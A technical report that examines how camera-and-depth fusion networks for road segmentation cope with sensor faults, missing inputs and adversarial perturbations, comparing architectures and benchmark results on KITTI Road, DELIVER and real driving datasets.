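# Robustness of camera and depth fusion for road segmentation under sensor attacks and failures

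## What does a road segmentation network do, and how can its sensors fail?

Road segmentation labels each pixel of an image taken from a vehicle as drivable road or not. It is also called freespace detection or drivable-area detection. The network outputs a mask, an image of the same size that holds each pixel's probability of being road or, after a final cut-off, its label. Many of the most accurate networks take two inputs, a red-green-blue (RGB) colour image and a depth image, whose pixel values are distances. A network that combines several sensor inputs into one prediction is called a fusion network.

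Other parts of the driving system use the mask, such as trajectory prediction and path planning (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *SNE-RoadSeg*). A planner works in metres, but a mask drawn in the camera's perspective has only pixels. A pixel near the bottom of the picture covers a few square centimetres of asphalt, while one near the horizon covers several square metres. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why newer methods instead predict a map of the ground from above. The same survey warns against equating drivable space with road surface. For example, asphalt behind a row of cones looks like road but is closed to traffic.

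Real vehicles have encountered that difference. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 Waymo driverless systems. Cars had entered freeway construction zones, partly because the software failed to recognise them, and seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. The filing does not mention a road segmentation network, so it illustrates the consequence of such an error but is little evidence of its source. A perfect mask would not prevent every such case either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on.

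### Two errors with different costs

If road is the positive class, a false positive is verge, kerb or an obstacle that the network labels as road, and a false negative is open road that it labels as blocked. A false positive can steer the car into something, while a false negative leaves the planner less usable space and may make it brake or swerve unnecessarily. Most evidence about the consequences of such errors comes from object detection, where the obstacle is the positive class, so a missed obstacle is a false negative rather than a false positive.

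Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, put both object-detection errors into physical units. For a car moving at speed $v$ towards a stationary object at distance $R$, with reaction time $t$, the braking needed to stop in time is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop for an object 25 metres ahead by braking gently, at 1.4 m/s². If the system first detects the object at 10 metres, the vehicle must brake three times as hard, at 4.2 m/s². For missed obstacles, Kaul and colleagues record the peak braking required. For phantom objects, they add up the speed lost to unnecessary braking. One phantom in their data lasted 19 seconds and accounted for 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h) of lost speed, although no single frame required braking above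 1.6 m/s². Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds they chose for criticality, so a raw count of errors is a poor measure of danger.

Missed obstacles at high speed look like the most dangerous errors. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), another study of object detection, the perception system lost the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Needless braking also injures people, mostly when traffic behind hits the braking car. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links unexpected hard braking by Zoox's automated cars to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may be related to unexpected braking, and gives a wrongly perceived risk ahead as one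 of three possible triggers. Neither document traces the braking to a road mask, but a faulty mask could plausibly cause it. On the flooded-road dataset *FRED* (2026), existing segmentation methods labeled dry road as water because of shadows and uneven surfaces.

### What the two inputs contain

An RGB image stores three brightness values per pixel. It captures paint, texture and the colour change between asphalt and grass, but contains no direct measurement of distance. Darkness, glare, hard shadows, fog, motion blur and a dirty lens all degrade it.

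A depth image stores one distance per pixel, usually measured along the camera's viewing axis. On a flat road, as on any plane, one divided by the depth is a linear function of the pixel's row and column. The surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface, which software can compute from depth) therefore stays almost constant across the road and changes abruptly at a kerb or a car. Shade and worn paint do not affect this pattern, but a lawn level with the road barely changes it either, so depth is of little use for telling the lawn from the road.

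Colour and depth inputs therefore lead to errors in different places, which is the reason for fusing them. In *Fast Road Segmentation via Uncertainty-aware Symmetric Network*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained one road segmentation network on colour alone and another on depth alone, and the two produced different false positives. Tree shade made the colour half of their fusion network uncertain, while distant road boundaries made the depth half uncertain.

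How a depth image fails depends on where it comes from. There are three common sources.

Stereo matching uses two cameras side by side. An algorithm finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. This shift, the disparity $d$, gives the depth $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Depth errors grow with the square of the distance. With $f$ = 700 pixels and $B$ = 0.5 metres, a disparity one pixel too small turns 10 metres into 10.3, and 40 metres into 45. Fritsch, Kühnl and Geiger, in *A New Performance Measure and Evaluation Benchmark for Road Detection Algorithms*, therefore describe stereo depth as accurate only at close range. Matching also fails on textureless asphalt, on repeating patterns such as railings, on reflections in a wet road, and wherever only one camera has a clear view. A knock that slightly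 shifts one camera makes every depth measurement unreliable.

LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, so it works at night. To make a depth image, software projects the measured points into the camera's picture. Most pixels receive no point, so an interpolation step fills the gaps. Rain and fog thin out the returns or add false ones, and very dark or mirror-like surfaces may send back nothing. The projection also needs the exact relative position and orientation of the laser and camera. A rotation error of one degree shifts a point at a distance of 50 metres by almost 90 centimetres, enough to misplace a kerb.

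The third source is a second neural network that estimates depth from a single colour image. Many different scenes can produce the same image (a small car nearby or a large one far away, for example), so the network relies on patterns in its training data. Its typical faults are a wrong overall scale and errors on unfamiliar objects or camera positions. These faults are hard to spot because the output is a smooth, complete depth image, with no holes where the estimate is wrong.

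### When two inputs are really one

Faults in a camera also affect any depth computed from its images. Stereo matching normally uses the same image that the fusion network takes as its colour input, so glare or mud on that lens damages both inputs. Depth estimated from a single image is computed from the colour image, so it adds no new measurement, only what the estimating network learned in training.

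Depth provides less redundancy when it is computed from the camera's own images. Suppose that the colour and depth images are each unusable in 1% of frames. If they fail independently, both are unusable in 0.01% of frames. If the depth comes from the failing camera, both are unusable in 1%, a hundred times as often. An experiment that darkens the colour image but leaves the depth image clean is therefore reasonably realistic for a car with LiDAR, but those conditions will seldom occur in a car with only cameras.

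### How researchers score a mask

All the usual scores are calculated from four pixel counts. For example, suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 400 are road. A network marks 390 pixels as road and is correct on 360 of them. That gives 360 true positives, 30 false positives, 40 false negatives and 570 true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 360/390 = 92.3% |
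| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 360/400 = 90.0% |
| F-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 720/790 = 91.1% |
| IoU, road | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 360/430 = 83.7% |
| IoU, not road | TN / (TN + FP + FN) | 570/640 = 89.1% |
| mIoU | mean of the IoUs over classes | 86.4% |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. For a single class, either score can be computed from the other using F = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). IoU is lower except when both are 0 or 1, so it is a mistake to compare an F-score in one paper directly with an IoU in another.

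F-score and IoU also do not distinguish false positives from false negatives. If the 30 false positives and 40 false negatives were swapped, both road scores would stay the same, even though more obstacle pixels would be labelled as road. The change would show only in precision and recall, read separately.

MaxF, the main measure on the KITTI Road benchmark, is the highest F-score a network reaches at any threshold for turning its probabilities into labels. It lets researchers compare networks without agreeing on a threshold. In robustness tests, however, MaxF can overstate how well a network would perform on the road, because the evaluator chooses the best threshold after seeing the results on the damaged images, while a car has to use one fixed in advance.

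### KITTI Road and DELIVER

KITTI Road is a set of real street scenes recorded from a car with stereo cameras, a laser scanner and GPS. KITTI's *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013* (2013) contains 289 training and 290 test images in three groups: unmarked urban roads, marked two-way roads, and marked roads with several lanes. The organisers labelled the road areas by hand and keep the test labels private. The recordings come from only five days, and traffic was light, so the road is often in full view. The benchmark contains no deliberately damaged inputs, so anyone who wants to study sensor faults on it has to add them.

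The evaluation scores the network's output as seen from above, on a grid of 5-centimetre cells covering an area 20 metres wide, from 6 to 46 metres ahead of the car, 320,000 cells in all. This scoring is forgiving. If half the cells are road, a network that wrongly labels one car-sized patch (4.5 by 1.8 metres) as road and gets everything else right still scores an F of 99.0%. Fritsch and colleagues themselves wrote that pixel-level performance is "of limited value for vehicle control", and they proposed a second test that fits a driving corridor to the result. That test covers only the car's own lane on marked two-way roads.

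DELIVER takes the opposite approach, with simulated scenes and built-in faults. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Arbitrary-Modal Semantic Segmentation*, generated it with the driving simulator CARLA. The task is wider than road segmentation: the network must assign every pixel of the scene to one of 25 classes. Each frame comes with colour, depth, LiDAR and the output of an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. The usual experiments use the 7,885 front-view frames, 3,983 for training, 2,005 for validation and 1,897 for testing. There are five weathers (cloudy, foggy, night, rainy and sunny) and, within each, five sensor corner cases:

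- motion blur in the colour image
- over-exposure
- under-exposure
- LiDAR jitter, with random shifts of up to 1 degree and 1 centimetre on each axis
- an event camera at a quarter of its normal resolution

None of DELIVER's five sensor failures affects the depth image. The CARLA simulator computes depth from scene geometry, so night and fog don't degrade it either. A network that relies heavily on depth will therefore appear more robust on DELIVER than it would with a real stereo pair.

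### Corruption, loss and attack

This report distinguishes four sensor conditions. In natural corruption, a sensor still delivers data, but weather, light, wear or electronic noise has degraded it. In partial loss, some of the data are missing, for instance behind a patch of mud. In total loss, a whole input is missing, and the network usually keeps running on an image of zeros. An attack is a change that someone chooses in order to cause an error. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests the first three on DELIVER by adding random noise, setting a random share of an input to zero, and setting all of it to zero, respectively.

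A claim about attacks means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. One example: the attacker knows the network completely, may alter each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, cannot touch the depth image, and wants a parked car labelled as road. Complete knowledge, including the network's internal weights, makes this a white-box attack. It lets the attacker calculate how each input value influences the output. The resulting change is an adversarial perturbation, an input change optimised to make the network err. With colour image $x$, depth image $z$, true mask $y$, network $f$ and an error measure $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

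$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta,\, z),\, y\big),$$

where the condition under "max" limits how far any single value may move. If the car estimates depth from the colour image, $z$ moves with $x$, and the promise to leave depth alone is empty.

Good results under random faults do not limit the damage such an attacker can do, because an average weights each fault by how often it occurs, while an attacker can choose the most damaging one. Liao and colleagues report that CMNeXt, the network published with DELIVER, reaches an mIoU of 66.3% on whole-scene segmentation with all four sensors working. If each sensor independently fails one time in ten, their formula gives an expected score of about 60%. By their figures, an attacker able to disable just one sensor would pick depth, which lowers the score to 22.9%. Losing both colour and depth lowers it to 3.2%.

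That attacker could choose from fifteen sensor combinations. An attacker who makes small changes to pixels has far more options, so the gap between random and deliberate changes can be even wider. Suppose a decision depends about equally on 10,000 input values, and each can move up or down by the same tiny amount. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their total effect grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is about 100 times the effect of changing one value. An attacker who knows which way to move each value can make all the effects add up, for a total of about 10,000 times. Real networks are not linear like this example, but they are often close to linear for small changes. Running more random trials only improves the estimate of the average damage, and even the worst result of an optimised attack only shows that the damage can be at least that large.

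## How do these networks combine colour and depth?

Several of the leading networks on KITTI Road build on SNE-RoadSeg, which Fan and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers later used it to demonstrate MMCert, a method for proving robustness. SNE-RoadSeg converts the depth image into surface normals, passes colour and normals through two separate encoders, adds the encoders' outputs, and decodes the sum into a road mask. Each of these steps affects how much harm a faulty depth image can do.

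### From depth to surface normals

Let $X$ point right, $Y$ down and $Z$ forward from the camera, and let $f$ be the focal length in pixels. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ appears in column $x = x_0 + fX/Z$ and row $y = y_0 + fY/Z$, where $(x_0, y_0)$ is the image centre. If the point lies on the plane $n_xX + n_yY + n_zZ + d = 0$, dividing by $Z$ and substituting gives

$$\frac{1}{Z} = -\frac{1}{d}\left(n_x\frac{x-x_0}{f} + n_y\frac{y-y_0}{f} + n_z\right).$$

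On any plane, inverse depth therefore has a constant slope $g_x$ per column and $g_y$ per row. Up to a common factor, $n_x = f g_x$ and $n_y = f g_y$. SNE-RoadSeg measures both slopes by subtracting the inverse depths of the pixels on either side. For the third component it uses the fact that a step along a surface is perpendicular to the surface's normal. A neighbouring point displaced by $(\Delta X, \Delta Y, \Delta Z)$ gives

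$$n_z = -\frac{f\,(g_x\,\Delta X + g_y\,\Delta Y)}{\Delta Z}.$$

Each neighbour supplies one candidate normal, and the estimator picks the direction that agrees best with all of them on average.

We can check this on a level road. If the camera is at height $h$ and points horizontally, every road point has $Y = h$, so $1/Z = (y-y_0)/(fh)$. Then $g_x = 0$, $g_y = 1/(fh)$ and $\Delta Y = 0$, so the normal is vertical at every distance. The back of a parked car has a horizontal normal. However, a pavement has the same normal as the road beside it. Fan and colleagues show that SNE-RoadSeg can mark parts of pavements as road, especially where the two surfaces also look alike.

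### How depth errors reach the normals

The conversion cancels some depth errors and magnifies others. Suppose a fault multiplies every depth by the same factor $c$. Both slopes are divided by $c$, while $\Delta X$, $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta Z$ are all multiplied by it, so their ratios stay the same. The whole normal is therefore divided by $c$, and rescaling it to length one cancels the change. If a depth image halves every distance, a network that takes only colour and normals receives the same input as it would without the fault. Its mask stays correct but does not reveal the fault, and a planner that uses the same depth image to convert the mask to metres will put the road in the wrong place.

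A constant stereo error also nearly disappears. In the earlier stereo example, with a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, making every disparity one pixel too small only subtracts a constant from inverse depth and does not change either slope. For a camera 1.65 metres above the ground, this error makes the road appear to tilt by about a quarter of a degree.

Errors that differ between neighbouring pixels are much worse, because the slopes come from small differences. On the level road $Z = fh/(y-y_0)$, so moving up one row adds about

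$$\frac{Z^2}{fh}$$

to the depth. With $f$ = 721 pixels and $h$ = 1.65 metres, which is close to the set-up on KITTI's car, one row spans 0.08 metres of road at a distance of 10 metres, 0.34 metres at 20, and 1.3 metres at 40. Now suppose that, at 20 metres, the depth in the upper of two rows is 0.34 metres too short. Both rows then lie at the same distance, and the road between them looks like a small vertical step. Estimators soften this by using several neighbours, but the noise is still as large as the signal.

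With stereo depth, distant road is just as vulnerable to noise as near road. Each image row covers more road at a distance, but the depth error also grows with the square of the distance, and the two effects cancel. On a level road the disparity changes by $B/h$ pixels per row, where $B$ is the distance between the cameras. For the cameras above, this is 0.3 pixels at any distance, so noise of about a third of a pixel between rows is enough to swamp the slope.

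Even normals computed from good depth data are fairly rough. The original estimator assumes that any two candidate normals differ by less than 90 degrees, which can fail at the edges of objects. Its 2021 successor, SNE-RoadSeg+ (Wang, Fan and colleagues), drops that assumption, but the average error fell only from 15.4 to 15.1 degrees on outdoor scenes from DIODE, a dataset of real depth images with known normals. That average covers every surface in the scene, and the error is probably lower on smooth road than on most surfaces.

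### Two encoders and a sum

An encoder is a stack of layers that turns an image into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place. SNE-RoadSeg has two encoders with the same structure, one for colour and one for normals, both based on the image-recognition network ResNet-152. Each produces feature maps at five resolutions, from 64 maps at the finest to 2,048 at the coarsest. At each resolution, the network adds the two encoders' maps together, number by number.

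A decoder then enlarges these sums step by step to full resolution. Shortcuts called skip connections bring in fine detail that the coarse levels have lost. Earlier designs such as U-Net connect the encoder and decoder only at equal resolutions, whereas SNE-RoadSeg connects the levels densely. The last layer computes the probability that each pixel is road.

Adding a colour feature to a normal feature produces a sum from which the two original values cannot be recovered. For example, 3 and −1 add up to 2, and so do 0 and 2. If damaged depth changes the normal feature, the decoder receives only a different total. Adding features position by position also requires the two inputs to be aligned. *A glance over the past decade* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists inaccurate calibration between camera and LiDAR among the causes of poor fusion.

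### Early, middle and late fusion

SNE-RoadSeg uses middle fusion, in which each input passes through some layers of its own before the network combines the features. In early fusion, the network stacks colour and depth as channels of a single image, and its first layer mixes them. Every later feature depends on both inputs, so a bad depth value can affect the rest of the computation.

Late fusion runs two complete networks and combines only their predictions, which limits the harm that one corrupted input can do. Suppose the colour network gives a parked car a road probability of 0.1, and the depth network, working from a corrupted image, gives it 0.95. The equal average is 0.525, just enough to label the car as road at a threshold of 0.5. However, a corrupted depth image can never move an equal average by more than 0.5, while a sum of features in the middle of a network has no such built-in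 limit. The drawback of late fusion is that the network can't learn fine-grained combinations, such as "grey and level". USNet, the uncertainty-aware network of Chang and colleagues, also keeps its two halves apart until late in the computation.

Fan and colleagues compared early with middle fusion on R2D, their simulated road dataset of 11,430 image pairs. They trained the largest version of their network on different inputs:

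| Input and design | Road IoU |
|---|---|
| Colour only | 86.6% |
| Depth only | 92.4% |
| Normals only | 94.5% |
| Colour and depth, stacked (early) | 89.0% |
| Colour and normals, stacked (early) | 93.0% |
| Colour and normals, two encoders (middle) | 96.7% |

Both stacked versions scored lower than the same network given only the geometric input, even though colour contains useful information, since the two-encoder version gained 2.2 points from it. One plausible reason for the stacked versions' lower scores is that R2D includes rain and sunset, which degrade the colour image but not the simulated depth. The two-encoder network is also larger than the stacked ones, so some of its advantage may come from size. The decoder mattered less, with an IoU of 95.2% without skip connections, 95.9% with connections only at equal resolutions, and 96.7% with dense connections.

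### Attention and recalibration

SNE-RoadSeg+ kept addition as its fusion method and mainly changed the surface-normal estimator and the decoder. During training, every decoder level produces its own road mask, so engineers can later remove the upper levels to save time without retraining the network. Its successor, SNE-RoadSegV2, added what the 2025 review calls "holistic attention".

Attention computes similarity scores between features and uses them as weights to mix those features. The weights therefore depend on the image, unlike those in an ordinary layer, which are fixed after training. In *RoadFormer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that plain addition is indiscriminate and produces conflicting features. Their network also has two encoders, but it places the colour and normal channels side by side, mixes all of them using attention, and adds the mixture to the originals. A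 recalibration step then averages each channel over the whole image, computes a factor for each channel from all the averages, and multiplies each channel by its factor.

This recalibration multiplies each channel $F$ by $1+s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, so it can't switch a sensor off. At most, it doubles the good channels and leaves the bad ones unchanged. Each channel also has a single factor for the whole image, so the step can't discount normals only in the part of the image where stereo matching failed.

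*ORFD* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces OFF-Net, an off-road network for colour and LiDAR that has a similar property. OFF-Net computes a gate $a$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the colour features by $1+a$ and the surface-normal features by $2-a$. The ratio of the two weights therefore stays between one half and two.

*RoadFormer+* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) processes both inputs in turn with one shared encoder and has 152 million parameters, compared with 207 million for the equivalent RoadFormer. Separate branches then handle broad context and local detail. In the context branch, attention compares colour features with surface-normal features so that each can correct noise in the other. The channel scaling factors again lie between 1 and 2. A final module can scale whole rows and columns almost to zero, but it acts after colour and normals have merged, so it weakens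 both together. Later layers may still learn to reduce the influence of a bad input, but the structure does not guarantee this.

*Depth Matters* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiPFormer, which takes raw depth instead of normals. Attention-based networks need an encoding of where each image patch lies. DiPFormer learns this encoding from depth, so it reflects position in the scene as well as in the image. Depth features then determine which parts of a condensed colour image each location draws on. On KITTI-360, a real street dataset for whole-scene segmentation, the colour-only baseline reached 59.7% mIoU. Adding both depth mechanisms raised this to 67.1%, and adding a new decoder raised it further to 68.7%.

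In this design, wrong depth can misdirect the attention, so that the network mixes good colour features in the wrong proportions. A uniform scale error in the depth also no longer cancels out, because no step converts depth to normals. Chen and colleagues say their depth code can ignore noise. Their evidence is accuracy on ordinary datasets, including the street dataset Cityscapes, which has noisy depth images, but they did not add noise deliberately.

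### Does recalibration protect against bad normals?

Huang and colleagues go further, writing that recalibration and enhancement work by "preventing performance degradation even when surface normal information is inaccurate". If that held in general, faulty depth would be much less of a concern.

Huang and colleagues' evidence comes from Cityscapes, where they computed depth with a stereo network trained on KITTI, so the normals contain errors. On whole-scene segmentation, the colour-only network Mask2Former reached an mIoU of 74.8%. With colour and normals, SNE-RoadSeg reached 53.4%, RoadFormer 76.2% and the comparable version of RoadFormer+ 77.6%. They conclude that inaccurate normals harm segmentation when features are fused by simple addition, and that recalibration prevents this.

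Other results in the same comparison don't fit that explanation well. Two more fusion networks, CMX and CAINet, also recalibrate their features, but they scored 73.5% and 62.4%, both below Mask2Former. Simple fusion can also outperform colour-only networks. Li and colleagues describe the older fusion networks, including RTFNet, as using basic addition or concatenation. When they reduced Cityscapes to road against everything else, RTFNet reached a road IoU of 94.1%, slightly ahead of all four colour-only networks.

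Stronger evidence comes from an ablation in which Li and colleagues removed parts of RoadFormer and retrained it. Without the attention module or the recalibration, it still reached a road IoU of 95.1%, about a point above the best colour-only network. Both modules together raised that to 95.8%, so they do seem to help, but most of RoadFormer's lead must come from something else, perhaps its newer encoder and decoder.

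A second input can make a network less accurate even with a learned gate, as happened with OFF-Net. On ORFD, Min and colleagues' dataset of off-road scenes, the network had an IoU of 67.5% with colour alone. When they added a depth image made by filling the gaps between LiDAR points, the score dropped to 64.8%, even though the network could have learned to ignore the new input during training. They attribute the drop to the interpolation, but that can't fully explain it, since they also computed the surface normals from dense depth images, and colour with normals reached 82.3%. The form in which depth enters the network seems to matter at least as much as the gate.

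OFF-Net's gate is much simpler than the fusion block in RoadFormer+, so none of this refutes Huang and colleagues. But they never varied the quality of the normals or reported a colour-only version of their own network on Cityscapes. A proper test would add increasing row-to-row noise to the depth data of one trained RoadFormer+ and find the noise level at which its score falls below that of the colour-only version. For now, the claim is a plausible interpretation of results on a single dataset.

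### Scores on undamaged images

In March 2026, the top eight networks on the combined urban test of the KITTI Road benchmark scored between 97.50% and 97.60% MaxF. The table shows the networks discussed here, the leader (GLoDeR), and LFD-RoadSeg, a fast network that uses only colour. Each network's two error rates are measured at the threshold that gives its MaxF.

| Network | MaxF | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
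|---|---|---|---|
| GLoDeR | 97.60% | 1.50% | 2.09% |
| DiPFormer | 97.57% | 1.47% | 2.21% |
| RoadFormer+ | 97.56% | 1.42% | 2.31% |
| SNE-RoadSegV2 | 97.55% | 1.34% | 2.47% |
| RoadFormer | 97.50% | 1.57% | 2.16% |
| SNE-RoadSeg+ | 97.50% | 1.43% | 2.42% |
| SNE-RoadSeg | 96.75% | 1.70% | 3.39% |
| LFD-RoadSeg | 95.21% | 2.56% | 4.92% |

A gap of 0.1 points is tiny, roughly the effect of mislabelling one car-sized patch in every tenth image. The ranking also depends on which kind of error matters. SNE-RoadSegV2 marks less non-road as road than GLoDeR does, and DMFN, in thirteenth place with 96.96%, has the lowest false-positive rate of the top twenty, at 1.11%.

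In their 2025 review, Fan and colleagues call road surface detection "a well-solved problem" and say accuracy on public datasets has nearly reached its ceiling. That is fair for clear daytime images with working sensors. But KITTI Road contains no deliberately damaged inputs, so GLoDeR's 0.85-point lead over SNE-RoadSeg there is no reason to expect it to cope better with a failed sensor.

The benefit of depth is clearer for potholes. On SYN-UDTIRI, a simulated dataset of damaged roads, Li and colleagues found that colour-only networks segmented the open road with an IoU above 98.5%, against more than 99.5% for fusion networks. For the road defects themselves, the best colour-only network reached 46.9% and RoadFormer 93.5%. A pothole can look like a stain or a patch of repaired asphalt, but its shape distinguishes it, at least when the simulator supplies clean depth.

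### The case for leaving depth out

Using depth is also slower and more expensive, and a camera-only network may do well enough without it. *ROD* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for off-road driving, where a fast vehicle needs frequent updates. It reports that OFF-Net ran at 1.6 frames per second on ORFD, a dataset that covers woodland, farmland, grassland and countryside in sun, rain, fog and snow. Computing the normals took 599 milliseconds per frame, while the network itself took only 31.

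ROD uses only the colour image. Its encoder comes from EfficientSAM, a compact segmentation model trained on a large image collection. Sun and colleagues froze that encoder and trained only a small decoder. ROD ran at 50 frames per second and reached an IoU of 96.7%, compared with 82.3% for OFF-Net and 92.5% for RoadFormer. The pre-trained encoder is a more likely cause of the higher score than the lack of depth input, because DeepLabv3+, an older colour-only network, reached only 70.0%.

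The accuracy result depends on one encoder. When Sun and colleagues tried four others, including one with 25 times as many parameters, IoU ranged from 92.7% to 93.7%, roughly level with the best fusion networks. They discuss the encoders' speeds but don't explain why one of the smallest beat all the rest by three points. No fusion network in the comparison used the same pre-trained encoder, so depth might still have improved accuracy.

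The speed advantage may also be smaller in other setups. KITTI lists SNE-RoadSeg+, which includes a surface normal estimator, at 0.08 seconds per image, though on smaller images and different hardware. Much of the 599 milliseconds may therefore be due to one implementation.

ROD has no depth input that can fail or be attacked, and no calibration between sensors that can drift, but it has nothing to fall back on when the camera fails. ORFD includes real fog, snow and darkness. Sun and colleagues show scenes in low light and bad weather where two fusion networks, OFF-Net and M2F2-Net, mistook sky for ground or roadside grass for road and ROD did not. They did not test ROD on blinded, dirty or manipulated camera images.

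## What happens when one sensor is missing or noisy?

Most tests of missing and noisy inputs cover whole-scene segmentation rather than road segmentation. The most comprehensive is Liao and colleagues' benchmark on DELIVER, the simulated driving dataset with colour, depth, LiDAR and event-camera images. They took five networks trained with all four sensors working, damaged the inputs, and measured the scores without retraining. All five networks use the same type and size of encoder, so differences in their scores should come mostly from how they fuse the sensors.

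CMNeXt uses the colour camera as its main input and the other sensors as supplements. GeminiFusion and StitchFusion treat all sensors alike. MAGIC and MAGIC++ compare each sensor's features with the combined features and rely most on the sensor that matches best. Liao and colleagues expected CMNeXt to depend heavily on the camera and the two MAGIC networks to be the most robust.

### Switching a sensor off

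The first test replaces a lost sensor's image with zeros. The table gives the mIoU over DELIVER's 25 classes. Event and LiDAR images are also zero in the first three columns, but restoring both changes the scores in the first column by at most 0.02 points.

| Network | Colour and depth | Depth only | Colour only | Event and LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.33 | 50.59 | 22.50 | 3.15 |
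| GeminiFusion | 66.93 | 54.73 | 15.89 | 1.70 |
| MAGIC | 66.10 | 58.39 | 42.72 | 1.90 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.33 | 58.12 | 41.10 | 2.15 |
| StitchFusion | 68.22 | 55.44 | 30.93 | 1.87 |

Every network's score drops more without depth (23 to 51 points) than without the camera (8 to 16 points).

Liao and colleagues instead conclude from the CMNeXt row that the network relies too much on colour, because its drop without the camera is the largest of the five. That is fair compared with the other networks, but CMNeXt loses nearly three times as much without depth as it does without the camera. Their grouping of the networks also explains less than they suggest. The MAGIC networks perform best, but they are two versions of one design, and GeminiFusion and StitchFusion differ by 15 points when only colour is left, even though they belong to the same group.

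### Missing information, or a network that can't use the rest?

Zhang and colleagues report that a network trained only on colour images reaches about 57%, much better than CMNeXt's 22.5% without depth. So most of CMNeXt's drop in performance is due to its training rather than to the missing information. It always had depth during training, so it never learned to work without it.

The LiDAR results show the same pattern. Zhang and Tan (2026), in *FuseAdapt*, report 58.0% for a CMNeXt trained on colour and LiDAR alone. The four-sensor CMNeXt, cut down to the same two inputs, scores 22.5%, the same as it scores with colour alone. With only those two sensors working, a car using the four-sensor model would gain nothing from LiDAR, its second distance sensor. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Semantic Segmentation with Balanced Modality Contributions*, measured how closely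 each sensor's features resembled the fused features in their own four-sensor network. Without their proposed balancing step, the similarity was 93% for depth and 88% for colour, but only 11% for LiDAR and 8% for the event camera.

These failures are avoidable. FuseAdapt scores 58.5% with only colour and 59.5% with only depth, because of both better training and a stronger pre-trained encoder.

The networks rely on depth rather than colour, most likely because DELIVER's simulated depth stays perfect when the colour image degrades. Minimising training error favours reliance on the input that is never wrong.

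Results with real depth fit this explanation. *GeomPrompt* (Jaganathan and Vela, 2026) zeroed the depth input of two networks on SUN RGB-D, a dataset of real indoor scenes. GeminiFusion fell from 52.7% to 43.4%, a loss of 9 points, compared with 51 on DELIVER. DFormer fell from 51.2% to 41.7%. The comparison with DELIVER is loose because the indoor GeminiFusion had a different encoder size and only two sensors, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

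Jaganathan and Vela also replaced the missing depth with depth that another network, Depth Anything V2, estimated from the same colour image. The best version brought DFormer back to 47.5%, recovering 5.8 of the 9.5 lost points. Since the estimate added no new measurement, much of the damage from a blank depth image comes from the blank input itself rather than from the loss of measured depth.

### Real driving data

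With real driving data, the camera can matter more than LiDAR, reversing the order. Zhang and Tan report tests on camera, event-camera and LiDAR images from MUSES, a dataset recorded on real roads in varied weather and light. MAGIC scores 49.0% with all three, 43.2% with only the camera and 23.0% with only LiDAR.

CMNeXt's score on MUSES drops sharply whichever sensor is missing. It falls from 46.7% to 10.3% when only the event camera is lost, although a CMNeXt trained without an event camera reaches 47.0%. The size of the average drop is uncertain because Tan and colleagues report an average score of 20.8% for CMNeXt across the missing-sensor cases, while Zhang and Tan report 10.8%. Both papers report an average of 33.3% for MAGIC.

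*Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (November 2026) comes closer to the RGB-depth case. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues trained whole-scene segmentation networks on colour, event and depth images from DSEC, a real driving dataset, then replaced some of the inputs with black images. The networks share one architecture but differ in their pre-training. The plain version, ViT, started from standard image-recognition weights. The second, MultiMAE, had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of several kinds of image. The third continued MultiMAE's pre-training on 16 driving datasets.

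| Pre-training | All three | No depth | No colour | Event only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 33.8 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| MultiMAE | 63.9 | 59.3 | 29.9 | 21.3 |
| MultiMAE plus driving data | 66.2 | 63.5 | 38.0 | 5.3 |

The best network loses less than 3 points without depth and 28 without colour, the opposite of the DELIVER result. One reason is that depth contributed little to begin with. The same network reaches 64.3% when trained on colour alone and 64.7% with depth added. Depth matters more for object detection on the same dataset, where average precision falls from 55.1% to 44.7% without it.

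Pre-training affects how well a network performs when a sensor is missing. With only colour input, the version pre-trained on driving data scores 59.2%, 5 points below the version trained for colour alone. For the plain ViT, that gap is 36 points, about as large as CMNeXt's on DELIVER.

The scores in the "no colour" column are too high for a real camera failure. Montello and colleagues computed the depth images from a stereo pair of colour cameras, so losing the camera that supplies the colour image removes the depth too. The last column then applies, and the best network would fall to 5.3%, not 38.0%.

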